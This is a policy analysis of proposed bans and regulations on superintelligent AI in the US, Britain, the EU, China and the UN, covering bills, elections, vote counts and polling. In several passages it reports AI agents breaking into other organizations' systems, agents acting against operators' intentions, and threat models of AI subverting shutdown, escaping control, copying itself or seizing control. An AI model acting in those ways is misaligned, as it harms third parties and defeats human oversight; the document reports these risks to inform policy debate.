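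On October 13, three weeks before the election, his campaign published a full plan. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) lists a pause on frontier AI, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a ban on recursive self-improvement. The plan builds on the Sanders-Casar bill and has a similarly low threshold for prohibiting AI, since it would ban any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks" or could escape human control.

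El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dismissed worries about AI in June as "fearmongering", and the plan attacked him for it. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million to support Rogers, while Guardrails Alliance backed El-Sayed. Curi reports that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the campaign's final stretch, though he tied it to jobs and affordability. Michigan voters could therefore choose between a candidate who wanted to ban superintelligence and one who thought the fears were overblown.

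El-Sayed won, but probably not because of the ban. *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects* (Mesa, 2026) describes a bitter contest that stayed centered on Israel. Two days before the election, the Democratic congresswoman Haley Stevens withdrew her support for El-Sayed and endorsed Rogers. El-Sayed had led by about 5 points in the final polling average, and Democrats had held the seat since 1979.

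The result still helps advocates, because it shows that a candidate can promise to ban superintelligence in a closely fought state and win. But it gives no evidence that the promise won many votes. Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina on the same night, so the promise isn't needed to explain why a Democrat held Michigan.

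## How lawmakers in the United States have responded

The Senate will have at least two members who want a permanent ban on superintelligence when Abdul El-Sayed joins Bernie Sanders there in January 2027. Sanders's bill with Greg Casar is the main attempt so far to write such a ban into federal law. Most lawmakers who have taken up AI would rather regulate it, and even that has gone slowly. In mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

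### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and released the text on September 23. Its main definition seems to have changed in between. Their summary from the announcement covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Reports on the later text leave out "match". The Associated Press describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

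The second part of the definition covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because this part depends on what a system could do, a company could not defend itself by showing that its AI had never attempted either.

The ban on building or deploying such systems is permanent. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, a new federal department would supervise its destruction.

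The pause applies to weaker systems that take 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations to train. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the pause would not cover DeepSeek-R1. Like the treaty's limit, the threshold would allow more capable systems each year as training methods improved.

According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give a president who dislikes the pause a reason to set up the department quickly. Nobody knows how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but most of its staff came from existing agencies.

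Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of scientific experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.

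People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would dissolve companies that broke it, a punishment the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The last part of the bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban, using international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi during the Chinese president's visit that week.

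Roll Call and the Associated Press name only one other backer in Congress, Casar, and neither lists any cosponsors. The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears also had reservations about the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and can imagine a pause of several years, until people know much more about regulation and alignment. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but he favored "a more measured approach".

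Steinhauser's group had already signed a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, along with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the signatories called the risks from advanced AI "plausibly existential". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a ban, also signed. It could ask Congress for standards first and still want a ban, because the signatories called these safeguards a minimum.

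### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

The words "match or exceed" caused alarm on the day of the announcement. A post that Marcus reproduced warned that the bill would ban any system matching human cognitive performance, and it got more than 300,000 views within hours. The worry was reasonable, because a current chatbot can match an ordinary adult at translation, tax questions and programming, and a prosecutor might call that a broad range of tasks.

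Removing "match" only partly solves the problem, because the definition as reported doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat. Beating the average adult at most tasks is much easier than beating the best expert at each one. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids this ambiguity by referring to AI that can outperform "all humans".

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to another part of the bill, a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's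 own functions.

Reason argues that existing models already have some of these traits. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they complained that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' current products would be illegal. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

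The breadth of the list matters more because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. An engineer who kept working on a model after a test suggested it could deceive people might therefore be prosecuted, even without meaning to build anything forbidden. The ban on possession could also apply to people who had only downloaded a model.

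Supporters could reply that the bill is deliberately broad. Casar highlighted the ban on precursor traits when he presented the bill, and someone who thinks AI that can hack and deceive is already too dangerous would want to outlaw it. That position is consistent, but supporters who take it can no longer claim that the bill would leave existing AI alone. Read this way, the bill is also much stricter than the ban on superintelligence that most pollsters have asked about.

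The other reply is that companies could keep their models by removing the forbidden traits, since the department would supervise such removals, according to the sponsors' summary. This might work for a narrow skill, such as detailed knowledge of how to make nerve agents. It is less promising for hacking, because an AI that can find security flaws to repair them can usually exploit them too.

Reason's objection is a strong criticism of the drafting, but better drafting could address much of it. Congress could keep the ban on superintelligence and require the regulator to watch for precursor traits instead of outlawing every system that has one.

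### A narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

By November, Casar was emphasizing a smaller goal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on November 11, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican support.

When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. The bill doesn't help much because, as Reason notes, it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Its nearest equivalent is automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which could describe an ordinary coding assistant at an AI company. A skinny bill would need to define the banned activity more clearly. For example, it might forbid a company from letting AI agents choose, run and approve the experiments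 that produce their successor unless a person signs off on each major step.

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported on September 29 that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was also preparing a broad AI bill that included a temporary ban. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a special committee of both chambers to take up automated AI research. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

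Amodei, who opposes even a pause, also wants "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A prohibition on full recursive self-improvement is therefore the only one that a leading AI company and the ban's sponsors both seem to support in some form. Both versions would probably delay superintelligence rather than cap capabilities, since people could still do the research themselves with AI's help.

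In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged both a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek.

### Three bills that regulate without banning

Members of Congress released two other major proposals in the week of that speech. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised version of an older bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced AI evaluated, and let the government block dangerous models. None would ban superintelligence by name.

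| Bill | Named backers | Main controls | Could it stop superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent prohibition | Yes, if the government could enforce it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if officials chose to block it |
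| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Federal approval before release | It could stop the release, but probably not the building |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and optional limits on growth in capabilities | Yes, if the regulator used its powers fully |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

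Obernolte introduced a bill in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's latest version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

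Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced AI model, with independent organizations doing the testing. This requirement would not apply while a company used a model only on its own computers, but advocates of a ban fear that a model could escape even at that stage. To prevent that, the government would have to notice the danger and use its power to block the model before the company applied for a license.

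Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal as well as external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company whose agents broke into another firm's network could have to pay for the damage.

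The bill's most important provision for superintelligence would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, set limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A strict regulator could probably use the same powers to hold AI below superintelligence for years, but a lenient one could let companies build it. The bill would leave that decision to officials, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would settle it in law.

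Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, its main rules would apply from January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The company's public position became more demanding in November, when Amodei called for embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement. Lawmakers who want to know what Anthropic would accept have reason to ask whether its lobbyists are promoting the draft bill or Amodei's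 November proposals.

### Republicans and the states

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known Republican supporter of strict limits in the Senate. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would set a mandatory safety standard rather than a ban, but a government that applied it strictly could keep a superintelligence off the market.

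Republican interest has grown since then. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with support from both parties, and Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican named on it. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has urged Republicans to answer voters' worries before the 2028 election with safeguards that still let America move fast. His position is probably closer to the center of the party than Hawley's, and it falls well short of a permanent ban.

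State governments have mostly chosen regulation as well. The Associated Press reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. New York's AI safety law, which Alex Bores helped write, also lets development continue.

A state could try to ban superintelligence within its borders, and a ban in California would matter most because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there. But a company could still train and operate a superintelligent system in Texas. Congress could also override a state ban, although it has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

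### How the Trump administration restrains AI

The Trump administration opposes strict AI regulation but has taken the toughest federal action against a frontier model so far. In June 2026, Trump issued an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require licenses. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

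In October, an analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. But a statute would normally set out who decides and on what grounds. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

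The June episode shows that a president might be able to keep a superintelligence off the market without a new law, at least for a while. It doesn't show that a president could stop a company from building one, since the government acted against models that already existed. A later president could also decide, without asking Congress, to stop using these powers.

In the autumn the administration turned to voluntary promises. Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January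 31, 2027.

The deadlines are tight, but an auditor can only report a danger. The accord includes no legal penalty for a company that ignores the report, and it does not limit what anyone may build.

Despite its name, the accord is about AI in general. On the day Trump signed it, he also ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order did not change the legal definition. If the new usage catches on, it could cause trouble for advocates of a ban, because voters may think a bill to "ban superintelligence" would ban the chatbots they use. Pollsters will also have to define the word even more carefully than before.

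### The votes that a ban would need

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. The leaders of each chamber will then send it to one or more committees, where most bills fail because the chair never schedules a vote. Sanders's earlier bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. Democrats will lead the committees from January, which makes hearings on a ban much more likely.

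If a committee approved the bill, the House could pass it by a simple majority. The Senate could too, but under its rules 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate. The main exception is for budget bills, and a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly not qualify, because its effect on the budget would be incidental to its purpose. The president could then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

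The 2024 elections left Republicans with 53 Senate seats and 220 House seats, and Democrats and their independent allies with 47 and 215. With gains of at least seven seats in the Senate and more than 40 in the House, Democrats will have about 54 senators and 255 representatives if they lost few or none of their own seats.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
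|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | About 255 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | About 54 | About 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 255 | About 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | About 54 | About 13 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes yes, but the bill has only two named backers. If ten Democratic senators opposed the ban, its supporters would need 16 Republicans to end debate and 23 to override a veto. Nothing in the coverage of the bill suggests that any Republican senator supports it.

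Before January 2029, a permanent ban could become law only if Trump changed his mind or a large part of his party opposed him. The Republicans who told Data for Progress they supported the package could make it less politically risky for their representatives to oppose him, but few of these voters have so far had a representative who voted that way.

Congress sometimes gets around a president's objections to a measure by adding it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, the only time it did so in his first term. Congress could add a short ban on fully automated AI research to such a bill if enough Republicans wanted it. A bill that creates a cabinet department and lets the government dissolve companies would be much harder to add.

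A law requiring independent audits and prompt reports of dangerous incidents is the most likely to pass. Republicans sponsored such a bill in July, the companies have already accepted outside auditors, and Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails. A law requiring federal approval before release is somewhat less likely. The administration already controls some releases informally, but it may not want Congress to limit its discretion. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities would probably meet more resistance than either.

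Hashim and colleagues see the new bills as a sign of rapid progress, because a few months earlier politicians had made only vague calls for action on AI. Congress could continue at that pace, particularly after a serious accident. But passing a capability cap would require a much larger shift in Congress than passing a law on audits.

### An attempt to get a halt from the courts

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court, which doesn't require 60 Senate votes or a president's signature. According to Claims Journal, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

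Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but the plaintiffs have to prove more than danger. California lets judges order a business to stop an unfair practice, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Human extinction hasn't happened, so the nonprofits will probably need to point to a smaller loss that has already occurred. They would then have to persuade a judge that halting a major industry was a suitable remedy for that loss.

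A victory in court would pause the development of superintelligence rather than ban it permanently. The ruling would bind the companies in the case but not a new competitor or a laboratory in China, and higher courts could reverse it. Congress could also pass a law allowing development to continue, but then the ban's opponents, rather than its supporters, would need to find 60 votes in the Senate.

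## Opinion and lawmakers outside the United States

An American ban would not stop a company from building superintelligence in another country. Britain matters more than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British lawmakers have debated a moratorium and proposed a ban, which the government does not support.

### What British lawmakers have signed

In December 2024, ControlAI began asking British lawmakers to endorse a short, three-paragraph statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins with the warnings about extinction from scientists and chief executives. It then praises specialized AI for science and medicine, but adds that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, it calls on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a promise from Labour's 2024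 election manifesto.

Lawmakers who sign therefore support mandatory safety standards, not a ban. ControlAI itself wants more, and its head, Andrea Miotti, says in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence.

The campaign had 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Ninety-three were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's published list names 44 members of the Commons.

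| Party at the 2024 election | MPs elected | MPs on ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 4 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 |

The list is cross-party, but it includes only 6 percent of Labour MPs and 2 percent of Conservative MPs. Most of the Conservative supporters are in the House of Lords, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Reform UK's absence could matter later because the party led national polls for much of 2025.

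About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That is impressive for a campaign with roughly three people working on Parliament, but politicians who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the idea than others. Labour politicians who signed were also supporting something their own party had promised. The comparison with other campaigns is useful, though lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. Before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, 412 MPs had signed a motion supporting such a law.

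The public seems more willing than its representatives to support a ban. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. TIME reported that 60 percent supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 63 percent supported prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. A law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release had 87 percent support.

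At least 47 percent of respondents must have supported both the ban and the safety law, so the poll cannot show which they would choose. It has the same main weaknesses as most American polls on a ban, and it is nearly two years old. Since then, AI agents have broken into other organizations' systems.

### From a moratorium debate to a bill

The House of Lords took up superintelligence three times in January 2026. On January 8, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI under control, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, followed an oral question on January 26 with a debate on January 29, where he asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

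Peers disagreed about what was possible. One asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international prohibition, according to Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bishop also urged ministers to support a moratorium. Another speaker, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would probably obstruct it while Trump was president. The House did not vote, because debates of this kind end without a vote.

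In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as widespread disruption to critical infrastructure. The power could help contain a dangerous superintelligence if ministers noticed the danger in time, but it would not stop a company from building one.

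Sobel went further on September 8 with a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would cover AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition depends on what a system could do to the state, not on how it compares with people at most cognitive tasks. A specialist hacking system that could paralyze the government might therefore be illegal even if it was useless at everything else.

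People who broke the law could face large fines or prison. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the British ban would not depend on one. It is therefore open to the same objection as a unilateral American ban.

Three days later, more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the milder statement, but only about one in twenty members signed it.

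The bill's second reading was due on Friday, November 13. Backbench bills debated on Fridays rarely become law without government support, because opponents can keep talking until time runs out.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured a November 19 debate on regulating advanced AI. It was to be the first on the subject in the House of Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

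Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, is probably the most senior British politician to call for a halt. In September, he proposed a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (Alencar, 2026, *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*). He presented the proposal as a way to break up concentrated power, an argument similar to Sanders's and Bannon's. Only one of his party's MPs is on ControlAI's list, so counting signatures can understate a party's interest.

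### The British government's answer

In December 2025, the UK government held that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In January 2026, it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). It was relying on the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, to spot any path toward superintelligence.

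The summer's incidents made ministers more worried. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on September 7 about cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend. But when lawmakers asked for a ban that month, the government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

Burnham instead wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

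On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

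The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20:

- AI must do what people want, and people must be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

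The first guardrail, read strictly, would rule out superintelligence for now, because nobody can yet show that people would be able to step in. But the announcement does not specify who would judge this or what would happen to a company that failed. The announcement is best understood as a plan for safety standards, although Burnham now describes the danger much as supporters of a ban do.

Ministers also met AI companies or their allies at least 530 times from late 2024 to the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, and met ControlAI about once. Such meetings are a normal part of government and don't show that companies dictated the policy. The British government also wants a larger domestic AI industry, as do some of the campaign's supporters. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), the Labour peer Luciana Berger calls for both heavy investment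 in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

### The European Union, Germany and Canada

The European Union has binding law on frontier AI but no ban on superintelligence. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. A company may still develop a model above that level, but it must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, which is listed in the act's accompanying code of practice. The European Commission can also restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. That could keep a dangerous superintelligence from European customers, but a company could still build it elsewhere.

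ControlAI is asking for more in Germany than it did in Britain. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* supports an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The page lists one supporter, the member of parliament Matthias David Mieves. The text was probably adapted from the Canadian campaign, because one sentence names Canada as the country that should negotiate this regime.

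In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. According to lgonza, the meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence and a new campaign to prohibit it. A committee that holds a hearing is interested in the subject, but its members may not support a ban.

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans and a median of 34 percent across all the countries. Majority support for a ban in the United States is therefore weak evidence of majority support in other countries.

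### China

The Chinese government has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI in more detail than its speeches suggest. In 2024, an official standards committee published a safety framework that discusses the risk of future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to seize control from humans. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as saying at a conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control". His statement could be a promise, a requirement or a prediction, and none of these would necessarily stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence.

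The Chinese government reacted coldly to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI down. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. China might still consider a treaty negotiated between equals, even if it objects to Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate first. It has generally favored a central role for the UN in governing AI, whereas the White House has rejected any new global structure.

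Claims about Chinese public opinion on a ban are mostly guesswork. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The question was also about AI products, not superintelligence.

Fear of the authorities makes Chinese polls harder to interpret. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent when the survey format concealed each person's answer. People may be just as reluctant to criticize a technology that the government promotes. Even an accurate poll would be weak evidence of what China will do, because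 its leaders do not have to win competitive elections.

### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel can describe the risks of superintelligence but is unlikely to recommend a ban, because its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The organizers gave examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission, but left governments to choose the red lines.

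This makes the call easier to support than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared a month later, but weaker evidence of support for a ban. A government could agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and still allow companies to build superintelligence. The call's deadline is less than a month away, and Britain is only beginning to seek agreement on its own, much looser guardrails.

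Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that AI company leaders also urged the UN to act in September 2026. The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A treaty would avoid the veto but bind only the countries that joined. The stated policies of the American, British and Chinese governments do not prohibit superintelligence, and neither does the EU's AI Act. A smaller country could start negotiations on a prohibition but could not make them succeed on its own.

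### Which governments a ban would need

The United States and China matter most because they have the companies closest to building superintelligence. Britain could restrict Google DeepMind's work in London, but its American parent company could move the work to California. A treaty between Britain, Canada and Germany would not cover most frontier development.

Some countries with few leading AI companies could make a ban much easier to enforce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory that AI systems need. If all three governments joined the ban, they could help inspectors track new chips and cut off a country that cheated. China is working to make its own chipmaking equipment, so this leverage may shrink.

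Public support in these places could matter as much as support in Britain, and pollsters could measure it by asking people in each place about the same treaty. South Korea is an important test because so few people there worry about AI. Its voters might still accept a treaty that the United States and China had both signed, but they would have less reason to give up chip sales for a ban that either country had refused to join.

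## Whether public support could sustain a ban for decades

A ban joined by the United States, China and the chip-making countries would still achieve little if one of them abandoned it after five years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a halt lasting decades, but no poll can show what Americans will want in 2045. Research on what happens to public opinion after a law passes and the record of earlier prohibitions are better guides, although neither allows a confident forecast.

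### Why support tends to fade

In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm" about solving it. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls as some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them and others get bored. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, though the laws and agencies created during the enthusiastic period often survive.

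Downs expected this to happen to problems that most people don't suffer from, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. Nobody has suffered from a superintelligence yet, and the companies trying to build one also sell tools that many people like, so concern about it looks vulnerable. But the end of humanity is a dramatic subject. Downs also thought concern about pollution would last longer than most, partly because people could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful villains. Sanders and Bannon both describe AI in similar terms.

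Support for further action can also fall without anyone losing interest. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien treated the public's demand for more of a policy, *R*, as the gap between the level people want, *P\**, and the level they have, *P*:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

When the government does more, public demand for further action falls. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on spending. Around 1980, about half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defense. By 1985, after several years of large increases, just over one in ten thought so.

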